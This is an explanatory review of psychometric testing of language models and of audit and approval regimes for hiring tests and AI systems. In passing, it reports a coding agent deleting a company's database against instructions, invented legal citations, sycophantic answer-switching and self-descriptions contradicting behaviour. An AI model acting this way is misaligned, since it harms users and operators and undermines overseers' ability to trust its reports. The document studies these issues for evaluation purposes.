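| Different models without personas | 0.2 | 0.4 | .20 |
| Repeated runs of one model | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The questionnaire is equally precise in all three rows. A reliability of .86 means that its scores separate the accountants from the people with unopened post. An auditor could not rely on that figure to compare two released models, because the difference between their scores would mostly be measurement error.

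Repeated runs can also make a small sample look large. Thirty runs of 25 models produce 750 sets of answers, but the sample is still 25 models. Jung and colleagues treated each model as one individual, as most researchers do, and left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be. Meyer and colleagues also treated each model as one individual, arguing that a model's default behaviour matters most for its actual use, but they say it is an open question what makes a "model individual".

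Different models are the right sample for most audits, because the auditor wants to know how one released system compares with others. An audit of a companion chatbot sold with a fixed character is an exception, because the respondent is the model together with the instructions that create the character.

### Items written for people

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, assessed the content of five Big Five inventories. They found that the original items did not describe language models adequately, but that items adapted for models could. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

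Meyer and colleagues give the example of the questionnaire item "I like to go to parties". A language model can answer 4 out of 5, but it has never been to a party, so it is hard to say what would make the answer correct.

Models sometimes give no usable answer. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English, five times in each language. They asked each question up to five times before recording it as unanswered, and 13 percent of items still went unanswered. The rate ranged from 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the Big Five inventory, it was 25 percent for extraversion and 27 percent for emotional stability, but it was below 4 percent for items about dominating or harming others.

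Some of these blanks were refusals or formatting failures, so not every blank means that the question made no sense for a model. Whatever their cause, blanks affect the scores, because Shao and colleagues averaged whichever items a model had answered, a common way to handle gaps. One model's extraversion score might then include "Am the life of the party" while another's includes only items about conversation, and the two scores would measure slightly different things.

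### Whether the answers form five traits

People's ratings of "Am always prepared" correlate much more strongly with their ratings of other conscientiousness items than with their ratings of extraversion items. Researchers use factor analysis to look for the smallest set of underlying dimensions that can account for such patterns, and they usually find five for Big Five inventories in human samples. If a model's answers do not group this way, the total of its answers to the "conscientiousness" items may not measure any single trait.

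The most favourable evidence comes from Gregory Serapio-García and his colleagues at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, whose study of 18 models appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They put varied persona descriptions in the prompts to create a sample of respondents. According to Jung and colleagues, the test showed high reliability and validity in 8 of the 18 models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that two measures of the same trait correlated at about .80 to .90 in the largest models trained to follow instructions. These results are good by the standards of human testing.

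Sühr, Dorner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023; published at a conference in 2025). They also asked models to play many personas, but used the BFI-2, a newer Big Five inventory. The answers did not reproduce the five factors. On a separate 50-item test given without personas, models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

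An earlier workshop paper by the same team gave the BFI-2 to three models and compared the results with human samples. A five-factor model fitted the answers badly, even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable. The test therefore failed the first step in checking for measurement invariance, so there is no basis for comparing the models' scores with human averages.

Zierahn and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested models rather than personas. Four of the five traits correlated at .92 or higher, so five separate scores would provide little more information than two. Comparisons between base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, and their instruction-tuned versions suggested that instruction tuning pushes scores towards socially desirable traits. The four traits may therefore reflect how strongly a model gives approved answers, though the correlations alone do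 not prove it.

#### Whether the studies conflict

The results of Serapio-García's team and Zierahn's team are compatible because they concern different samples. A persona description describes a character, and a model trained on human writing has had many chances to learn which traits go together. If the model consistently plays a cautious librarian, its answers to two inventories will agree. An actor who convincingly filled in a questionnaire as fifty characters would show the same skill, but we would learn very little about the actor from the answers.

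The disagreement with Sühr and colleagues is harder to explain, since both teams used personas. Part of it may come from the choice of models, as Serapio-García's team found good results in fewer than half of the models they tested. The teams also applied different tests. Total scores on two inventories can correlate strongly even if the individual items do not group as they do in people. In an extreme case, if every scale measured only the tendency to give approved answers, the two conscientiousness scores would correlate almost perfectly, but each would correlate nearly as well with agreeableness. Serapio-García's team checked for this by comparing correlations between different traits, so that tendency alone cannot explain their result. Still, a factor analysis of the items is a stricter test of whether they group as they do in people.

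Evidence from different models matters more than either persona study for an audit of a model in its default state, and that evidence is mostly unfavourable. Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores.

#### Stable answers without a known meaning

Shao and colleagues found recognisable differences between models, although that figure might suggest that they all answer alike. They trained statistical classifiers on four of the five rounds of testing and used them to identify which model had produced the answers in the fifth. The classifiers were right 81 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Classifiers trained on English answers identified models from their Chinese answers with up to 78 percent accuracy.

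The two studies need not contradict each other, because small differences can identify a model if they recur across enough items. But recognising a model does not require measuring a trait. Handwriting, for example, can identify a person, but employers learned long ago not to infer honesty from it. A model's habit of favouring one end of the scale also helps identify it, and Meyer and colleagues found that such habits were stable within models, particularly across similar questionnaires. Shao and colleagues do not claim that the profiles are personalities, and they write that more behavioural validation is needed.

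A more philosophical objection is that language models could not have a personality in the human sense, whatever answers they gave. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared model responses with six defining characteristics of personality in *LLMs Aren't Human* and concluded that models fully meet none of them. An auditor could accept this and still use the questionnaires, provided the scores predicted something worth knowing.

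### Test scores against behaviour in 17 models

Jung and colleagues chose tests of sexism, racism and morality, and paired each with a task that an ordinary user might give a chatbot.

| Test | Task | Behaviour scored |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for male and female candidates | Differences in the use of gender-stereotyped words |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to users who differ only in race | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users than for Black users |
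| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Advice that upholds a value such as care or authority |

Scores on the different tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores, for example, also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of .47. This agreement was not enough to show that the tests were valid, because correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", the kind of language that can count against women applying for senior jobs. Within several model families, larger models scored lower on the racism test but made more biased housing recommendations.

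One plausible explanation is that blunt items trigger safety training. A model learns to reject the statement that women are too easily offended, but a request for a reference letter doesn't look like a question about sexism. If so, an audit based on the questionnaire would reward models for recognising openly stated prejudice.

The study is too small to establish how strong the negative relation is. One model could not follow the task instructions, and with the remaining 16, a correlation has to exceed about .50 to be statistically significant. A true correlation of .40 could easily produce an observed value near zero. Each test also had only one matching task. Counting stereotyped words in letters captures one form of sexism, and a model might do better or worse when ranking candidates. The results are still strong enough to count against relying on these tests without further validation,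 because an auditor needs a positive relation and the study found none.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Perhaps human tests ask about the wrong qualities. Juan Manuel Contreras, the author of *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, tried to remove that explanation by writing 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers, agreeing too readily and refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. He kept 100 items, which formed five factors:

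- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request)
- deference (staying within the task and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (original and opinionated answers)
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help).

None of these factors matched a Big Five trait. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal checks, because the factors recurred when he split the data in half and each had a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93.

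To test whether the models' self-reported scores matched their behavior, Contreras gave them 20 ordinary user requests and collected 2,500 replies. Then 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the same five qualities, and three language models rated all 2,500. Across the five qualities, self-reports correlated .09 on average with the human ratings (95 percent confidence interval −.07 to .18). Human and machine ratings correlated .51 with each other, so observers could detect differences among the replies.

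Guardedness is the most telling case because its human ratings were the most reliable, yet self-reported guardedness correlated −.14 with them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation between self-reports and human ratings, at .40, though the confidence interval ran from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only .12 with the number of words in a reply.

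Comparing the average of .09 with the .13 that Loy and colleagues found for personality tests in hiring makes the models look better than they should. The two figures are close, and .13 lies inside Contreras's interval. But an employer uses conscientiousness to predict something else, such as sales, which many other things also affect, whereas Contreras's raters judged the same qualities that the items described, which should be much easier to match.

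His choice of human raters affected the result for responsiveness, where self-reports correlated .53 with ratings by language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant, and he treats it as suggestive. If it holds up, an auditor who used one language model to check another's questionnaire could find good support for a score that doesn't match how people would rate the same replies.

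Human ratings covered only about 12 replies per model, and 20 requests are a small sample of what users ask. The format may also explain some of the gap. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four options, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct items (average correlation −.07). The models may therefore be inconsistent across formats in general, rather than especially poor at describing themselves. Either way, an auditor would have little reason to rely on the questionnaire to predict conduct.

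### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that earlier studies had tested self-reports unfairly. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behaviours. Questions about what someone intends to do in a particular situation predict behaviour much better, with correlations around .47. They therefore wrote items about the exact task, such as intending to flip cards carefully in a card game, and compared them with Big Five items in 11 models.

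The four tasks tested how much risk the model took in a card game, whether it gave in to social pressure (sycophancy), how it adjusted its confidence in its answers (honesty), and how strongly it associated social groups with stereotypes. The model answered the questionnaire either earlier in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the first setup and in the second |
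|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as they do in people. The Big Five did not predict it. Only 3 of its 88 correlations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

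The relation between self-reported sycophancy and sycophantic behaviour disappeared once the researchers put the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate conversations. The model's self-reports stayed fairly consistent, but its behaviour under pressure changed when the questionnaire was no longer in view (last column). Answering questions about a course of action seems to have led the model to follow it. An auditor who put both parts in one conversation would have influenced the behaviour that the questionnaire was supposed to predict.

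Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more implicit bias. This is odd, but the researchers count it as consistent with theory because people sometimes show the same reversal. A dependable negative correlation could in principle be as useful as a positive one. But an auditor would need to know the direction beforehand, and a reader of the audit report would naturally take a promise of fairness as a good sign.

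Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations (.65 and .66). An auditor could not predict from the study whether a new model will resemble these two or the other nine.

#### Differences within a model and between models

Kocielnik and colleagues calculated these correlations within each model, across about 54 combinations of temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of words), random seed, instructions and questionnaire version. The correlations show whether a model behaves more cautiously under the settings where it reports more caution, which is also a different question from the one Jung and colleagues and Contreras asked.

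Self-reports can rise and fall with behaviour within every model and still be useless for comparing models. Suppose a new instruction raises model A's self-reported caution from 2 to 3 and its observed caution from 7 to 8. The same instruction raises model B's self-reported caution from 4 to 5 and its observed caution from 2 to 3. An auditor who approved the model with the higher self-report would choose B, even though it is much less cautious.

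Persona prompts generally made models' self-reports more varied and more consistent across conversations, but behaviour did not change to match, and for honesty the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from .53 to .38. Serapio-García's team had found that persona prompts shift the text a model writes in the expected direction. Both findings may be right, because an instruction to be outgoing can easily make a model's writing sound outgoing, while its decisions in a card game may depend on other things.

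#### Evidence from published incidents

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits and compared the profiles with ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. One of the closest matches for GPT-5.0 was the android Data from *Star Trek*. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent. The paper contrasts these ratings with invented legal citations and an April 2026 case in which a coding agent deleted a company's database despite instructions not to run destructive commands.

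These incidents show that systems can fail badly on qualities they claim to have, but they are weak evidence about the scores. Some involved versions or products that weren't tested, and nobody counted how often each model failed, which matters because even a generally careful agent can delete a database once. The study would need failure rates for the same 22 models to show whether those that call themselves careful fail less often. Its results do add to the evidence that consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, because the closed commercial models described themselves very coherently and the documented failures came mostly from such products.

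### Behavioural tests as an alternative

Auditors can still test models by observing their behaviour. Instead of using a questionnaire to ask a model whether it refuses ambiguous requests, an auditor can send it a hundred such requests and count the refusals. Hiring has the same distinction between a personality inventory and a work sample. The auditor still has to infer how the model will act in situations outside the test, but no longer has to trust its self-description. Jung and colleagues recommend behavioural tests that are close to real tasks but designed around a psychological theory, so that they cover the main parts of the construct.

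Psychometric methods are useful here because behavioural tests can fail too. The response bias that Meyer and colleagues found also affected choices between gambles, and on one behavioural task with balanced labels, Cronbach's alpha fell to −.52. A negative alpha means that choices that should correlate positively tended to correlate negatively. These tasks are still multiple-choice questions about imaginary bets, so they provide little evidence about, for instance, how an agent handles a customer's money.

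In Contreras's study, the reliability of the human ratings ranged from .31 to .62, which is enough for research but too low for a decision about one model. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising reliability from r to .80 takes .80 × (1 − r) ÷ (.20 × r) times as many ratings of similar quality. Guardedness, at .62, would need about two and a half times as many, or roughly 90 per model instead of 37. Verbosity, at .31, would need about nine times as many, or roughly 330.

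If behaviour depends on context, as sycophancy did in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, more ratings of the same situations would not be enough. A good test would therefore vary the topic, the user's tone and the earlier conversation, and show how much the results change. Meyer and colleagues point to two newer methods that include such variation. In one, researchers collect judgments on more than 100,000 words and separate each model's particular pattern from its general bias. In the other, they collect open-ended responses to many paraphrases of the same proposition and estimate how much the wording matters.

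If a behavioural test of this quality exists, an auditor can usually run it directly on the model, and a questionnaire that predicts the result adds little. Questionnaires would be most valuable for behaviour that is too rare or too dangerous to observe, such as an agent sabotaging its operator, but that is also where they are hardest to validate. Publishers of integrity tests had the same problem because employers catch few of the employees who steal.

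### A criterion study for one audit claim

Suppose a developer wants credit for its model's high score on a questionnaire about standing by correct answers. The developer is claiming that high-scoring models are less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. None of the studies above tested exactly this claim, but their problems suggest what a convincing study would include.

The researchers would first have to define the behaviour. They could ask a factual question, wait for a correct answer, have the user object twice without giving a reason, and measure the share of conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer. They should settle the wording and the scoring rule before collecting data, run the task on two separate sets of questions to estimate its reliability, and keep the questionnaire out of these conversations.

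To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation, the study would also need about 29 independent models if the correlation is .50 and about 47 if it is .40. Models from one family share data and training methods, so each adds less information than an independent model would. Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models came from 49 families, or about five each. If differences between families accounted for half the variation in scores and half the variation in behaviour, those 244 models would provide about as much information for estimating a correlation as 122 independent ones. The sample must also include models that give in easily and models that rarely do.

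Researchers should hold back some situations and some models until the end of the study. They could choose the items, the prompt format and any cut-off using questions about history and arithmetic, then check the prediction on medical and legal questions. They should hold back whole model families, because a rule that works for one version of Claude may work for the next only because the two are similar. For an audit with a cut-off, the most useful figure from this check would be the share of models scoring above the cut-off that still gave in often.

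Finally, the questionnaire and the behavioural task must use the same model version, system instructions and settings. Shao and colleagues recorded exact model identifiers, but they tried their second set of instructions in June 2026, two months after the first, and could not separate the effect of the new wording on the answers from the effect of model updates. Variants of a model also need separate testing, since Gemini 2.5 Flash left 17 percent of the study's items unanswered and Flash-Lite only 2 percent. After an update, an auditor would have to repeat the questionnaire and at least part of the behavioural task, because new training could change how a model describes itself without changing how it responds to an insistent user.

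## Bias audits, test approval and AI certification

Regulators, companies and professional bodies check AI systems and psychological tests in several ways, few of which require a criterion study. The checks differ in who carries them out, what the checker compares the system or test with, and what a good result allows, though people often use their names interchangeably.

| Check | Who performs it | Against what requirement | What a good result permits |
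|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer or an outsider | None needed, since the evaluator chooses what to measure | Nothing by itself |
| Audit | Preferably someone independent of the developer | Criteria set beforehand, such as a law or the vendor's own claims | Whatever a law or contract attaches to the report |
| Conformity assessment | The manufacturer or an approved outside body | Legal requirements or a technical standard | Sale or use of the product |
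| Certification | A body authorised to issue certificates | A published standard | A public claim to meet the standard, and sometimes sale |

A developer that measures how often its chatbot gives in to an insistent user is carrying out an evaluation, and can do what it likes with the result. If an outside firm compares the same figure with a limit set in advance, that is an audit. If the law bans the sale of chatbots that exceed the limit, the comparison becomes part of a conformity assessment. At the end, an authorised body may issue a certificate, which may cover only the company's procedures and not the chatbot.

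### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to use certain automated tools in hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

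For tools that sort applicants into those who advance and those who do not, the auditor compares selection rates as under the four-fifths rule. For tools that give scores, the auditor finds the median score, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest one. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply with the audit law, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under Title VII.

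Measuring at the median can hide a larger gap among the top scorers. Suppose 200 men and 200 women take a test, and 110 men (55%) and 90 women (45%) score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 60 scorers, 36 men and 24 women, a woman's chance of an interview is two-thirds of a man's, but the published ratio is still 0.82.

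The auditor does not have to check whether the scores predict job performance, and even random scores would usually produce good ratios. The required categories also leave out disability, so a bias audit would not detect the effect that the ACLU alleges Aon's personality test has on autistic applicants.

#### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because an employer that uses no such tool has nothing to post. Employers also have wide discretion to decide whether they must comply, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human judgment.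 An employer can therefore argue that it is exempt because its recruiters weigh the score along with everything else, which outsiders can't easily check.

The published reports are probably unrepresentative of the tools in use. An employer whose audit finds a large gap has a reason to drop the tool or withhold the report. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports a penalty of $500 for a first breach and $1,500 for later ones, far less than a discrimination suit would cost.

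In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the agency handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the agency had found one.

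According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Enforcement most needs to reach these employers, since applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know exists. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Stricter enforcement would produce more published ratios but no more evidence about job performance.

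### An audit of score stability

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, audited two hiring products, Crystal and Humantic AI, for a different fault. They tested whether the products' personality scores stayed the same when only something irrelevant to the job had changed. Both products inferred applicants' personalities from their résumés or LinkedIn profiles, without asking them any questions. Both gave scores on DiSC, a model with four traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness), and Humantic AI also gave Big Five scores.

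They collected material from 94 graduate students at New York University, bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000, and ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021. For each comparison, they scored two versions of each person's material and correlated the results across people. They required a correlation of at least .90, which a standard textbook gives as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations among the traits.

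| What changed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | .822 to .918 | .982 to .998 |
| Same résumé, scored about a month later | No change | .962 to .998 |
| Link to a LinkedIn profile added to the résumé | Not tested | .077 to .688 |
| LinkedIn profile in place of the résumé | .233 to .526 | As low as .090 |
| LinkedIn profile, seven to ten months later | .531 to .868 | .225 to .768 |

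Both companies let employers rank a candidate scored from a résumé against one scored from a LinkedIn profile. With correlations this low, the ranking could depend heavily on which document each candidate supplied. File format alone changed some people's Crystal scores substantially. Two students' steadiness scores rose from around 30 to around 60 when a PDF replaced plain text, and two others' fell by about as much.

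A bias audit could easily miss this fault. Crystal's median scores barely moved between versions, because the rises and falls among individuals cancelled out. If men's and women's scores are about equally unstable, the ratio between the groups stays close to 1.

Some of Humantic AI's scores were also misleadingly consistent, because the system permanently connected an email address to a LinkedIn link when a résumé contained both. When the researchers then submitted a blank page with only the email address on it, they got the same personality profile, which would have counted as perfect reliability in a retest.

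The study's limits make its exact figures uncertain. The students all worked in technical fields and may have been more alike than ordinary applicants, which would lower the correlations. Some of Humantic AI's paired scores were about four months apart, and people may have rewritten their LinkedIn profiles in between. The results also describe the products as they were five years ago. But these limits do not fully explain correlations near zero, and Crystal scored the résumés and LinkedIn profiles on the same day, so its results cannot be due to profiles changing between scorings.

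Rhea and colleagues distinguish internal audits, run by a company's own staff, from cooperative audits, run by insiders and outsiders together, and external audits, run by outsiders without the company's help. Humantic AI noticed their external audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The team declined in order to stay independent, which meant giving up a chance to see the training data. An external audit like this can show with few resources that a score is invalid, since a score that changes with the file format cannot be measuring personality well. But this audit could not have shown that a stable score was valid, because the researchers had no data on job performance.

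### Approval of tests before use

The United States has no general system for approving psychological tests, although Quinn McNemar proposed a bureau to do this in the 1960s. The American *Mental Measurements Yearbooks* have published expert reviews of commercial tests since 1938. *The internationalization of test reviewing* (2012) compares the American review system with Dutch, Brazilian, German and European ones.

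#### COTAN in the Netherlands

The Dutch psychological association founded its test committee, COTAN, in 1959 and began publishing ratings ten years later. *The Dutch review process for evaluating the quality of psychological tests* (Evers, Sijtsma and colleagues, 2010) describes how COTAN reviews tests. Two anonymous experts rate each test independently, and neither may review a test by a colleague in the same organisation. They must settle any disagreement over the final ratings before an editor makes the decision. The test's author can respond, but this changes the outcome in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

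The experts rate the test's theoretical basis, materials, manual, norms, reliability, construct validity and criterion validity. Each rating is insufficient, sufficient or good, and COTAN gives no overall grade, according to Boom's *De COTAN Documentatie is vernieuwd*. It originally gave one but dropped it because two tests could earn the same grade, one for good reliability and the other for good validity. An employer who reads the separate ratings can see when a test measures something consistently but nobody has shown that it predicts anything.

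COTAN sets stricter requirements for tests used in higher-stakes decisions. For important decisions, including hiring, it considers a reliability below .80 or a reference group of fewer than 300 people insufficient. Its reliability minimum is lower than the one Rhea and colleagues used. Crystal's scores would just have met it when the file format changed, but would still have fallen far short when a LinkedIn profile replaced the résumé.

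No Dutch law made the ratings binding when Evers and colleagues wrote. Publishers could keep selling tests with insufficient ratings, and psychologists could keep using them. The ratings had influence through publicity and purchasing, because some government bodies required COTAN-approved tests, as did many companies in their tenders. COTAN also warns users when a test's norms are 15 years old and rates the norms insufficient at 20 years.

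Test quality improved under this system, but unevenly. Between 1982 and 2009, the share of tests with insufficient reliability fell from 46 to 32 percent, and the share with insufficient construct validity fell from 57 to 34 percent. Criterion validity did not improve. In 2009 it was insufficient for 59 percent of 540 tests, mostly because nobody had researched it. The figure had been 67 percent in 2000, but in 2009 COTAN exempted 12 percent of the tests because they were not meant to predict anything. Excluding those tests, the 2009 figure was also about 67 percent. Public criticism evidently did not persuade publishers to pay for criterion validity studies, which are the most expensive kind.

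The ratings can become binding when another rule refers to them. Dutch schools that want to place a pupil in practical education, for example, have to use tests from a ministry list. Staatscourant's *Regeling screenings- en testinstrumenten lwoo en pro schooljaar 2025–2026* (2024) contains the list for 2025–26, which admits tests that COTAN or the national examinations board has approved. COTAN-rated tests leave the list when their norms are 15 years old, and two intelligence tests were in their last permitted year for that reason.

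The ministry still makes exceptions where evidence is missing. It provisionally allows two other intelligence tests that have too little research on criterion validity, including the Dutch version of a widely used Wechsler test for children. It also does not require social and emotional questionnaires to pass on criterion validity, because it considers predicting an outcome less important for them. These questionnaires include a personality inventory for 9- to 16-year-olds.

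#### SATEPSI in Brazil

Brazil went further after a period when many tests on sale had no validity studies and some were foreign tests translated without adaptation. In 2003 the Federal Council of Psychology, which regulates the profession, created an approval system called SATEPSI. Under Conselho Federal de Psicologia's *Resolução nº 31, de 15 de dezembro de 2022* (2022), a psychologist who uses a rejected or unreviewed test in practice commits an ethical offence, though research and teaching are exempt. Since Brazilian law reserves psychological testing for psychologists, this comes close to a ban on professional use of these tests.

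To be approved, a test needs a defined construct, a stated purpose and target population, and empirical evidence of validity and reliability. A foreign test needs studies on Brazilian samples, even if it is well regarded abroad. The Council requires evidence of validity but sets no minimum correlation with job performance, so an approved test may still predict performance poorly. Approval also does not cover every use. CRP SP's *Testes Psicológicos*, a leaflet from São Paulo's regional council, tells psychologists to use a test only in contexts and for purposes where studies gave favourable results.

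Approval lasts 15 years under the 2022 rules. If the publisher has not submitted revised studies by then, the test comes off the approved list. A publisher can resubmit a rejected test at any time. According to the leaflet, psychologists may use a rejected test only for research until it is approved.

Reviewers rejected many tests for lacking basic evidence. *Issues presented by instruments not approved on Satepsi* found 83 tests without approval, most of them measures of personality or intelligence. *Psychological Testing* analysed 59 rejection reports under the original 2003 rules. About 68 percent of the tests (40) had studies of norms, which show whether a score is above average, but only 5 percent (three) had validity studies, which provide evidence of what a score means.

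The approved list had 41 tests in 2003. *Mapping Psychological Tests in Brazil* (Oliveira, Costa and Pimenta, 2025) counted 162 in a search that ended in December 2024. This growth is consistent with a binding rule getting publishers to do research they would otherwise have skipped, though better training and statistical software may also have helped.

The Brazilian timetable would not suit language models. The time limits for appointing reviewers, reviewing the test, writing the report and reaching a decision add up to 110 working days, or about five months. Developers often release a new version sooner than that, and a 15-year approval would last far longer than the model. SATEPSI also does not cover psychometric audits of language models, because the resolution defines psychological tests as describing human behaviour.

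#### DIN 33430 in Germany

Germany's standards institute, DIN, regulates the hiring process instead of approving individual tests. Its standard DIN 33430, published in 2002 and revised in 2016, covers assessments of people's suitability for jobs. An employer that follows it first analyses what the job requires, then chooses interviews or tests with evidence that they measure those requirements. The standard also covers the qualifications of the people who run the assessment and the records they keep. Anyone using test norms has to check at least every eight years that the norms are still appropriate.

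The DIN standard is voluntary unless a contract or tender requires it. People can take an examination to show that they know its requirements, but DIN does not certify tests under the standard or keep a list of approved ones. An employer that ignores the standard loses only the right to claim compliance. A separate German committee reviews individual tests. Evers and colleagues counted 13 of its reviews since 2006, compared with 878 reviews in the Netherlands since 1982.

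A clear advantage of a process standard over a list of approved tests is that it makes the employer connect the test to the job. COTAN can rate an inventory's criterion validity as good, but the employer may be hiring for work that none of the studies covered. The disadvantage of a process standard is that the employer usually judges its own compliance.

### Certificates for AI companies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a similar process standard for AI. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Accredited firms inspect the organisation and issue certificates, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one. The inspectors check, for example, whether the company assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them. They do not test how a model behaves, so a buyer cannot judge a chatbot's behaviour from the certificate.

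The standard does not mention personality inventories. A company could include questionnaire scores in its risk assessment, and an inspector might check that the company had a procedure for choosing its measures. The company would still largely decide for itself whether the scores were valid.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for hiring tools and for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider must manage risks, examine its data for bias, document the system and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. For hiring tools, the provider performs the conformity assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can demand the documents later, but no outside body has to approve the tool before sale.

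The Act does not mention psychometric evidence, and "accuracy" could mean several things for a tool that infers personality. A vendor might report that its software reproduces people's questionnaire scores 80 percent of the time. An employer would still need to know whether those scores are relevant to the job.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards were late. In early 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed December 2, 2027 as the new date for uses such as hiring.

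The rules for general-purpose models took effect first, on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2, 2026. The strictest rules cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the risks they find.

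A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess a model's capabilities and propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. The code lists question-and-answer sets, realistic tasks and adversarial testing among the acceptable methods. It does not mention personality inventories, but a developer could submit one as a question-and-answer set.

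The developer would then have to meet the code's standard of rigour, which includes external validity, meaning that the results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Of the AI rules described here, this requirement comes closest to a duty to validate. Independent outside evaluators must normally also take part, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Commission's AI Office can check the evidence and run its own evaluations.

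The code's requirement covers only evidence about systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A company that advertised its chatbot as unusually conscientious, based on a Big Five score, would not have to validate that claim under the code. Signing the code also does not certify a model as safe.

### State laws in the United States

American states have mostly chosen notices, records and risk assessments over audits of hiring tools.

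- **California** requires businesses covered by its privacy law to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. They have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026, and the state's privacy agency can demand the assessments. Separate civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, do not require bias testing, but they make an employer's testing, or lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case.
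- **Illinois** has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions, and bars uses that discriminate. An older law makes employers report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to see in person.
- **Colorado** passed an act in 2024 that would have required employers to complete yearly impact assessments, including a description of how they measured the tool's performance. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and reopened it in 2026, so the 2024 text is not a safe guide to what employers must do now.

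None of these rules requires an employer to prove that a score predicts job performance, and none mentions psychometric evidence about the AI system itself. An employer could include a validation study in a California risk assessment, but no psychologist would have to review it.

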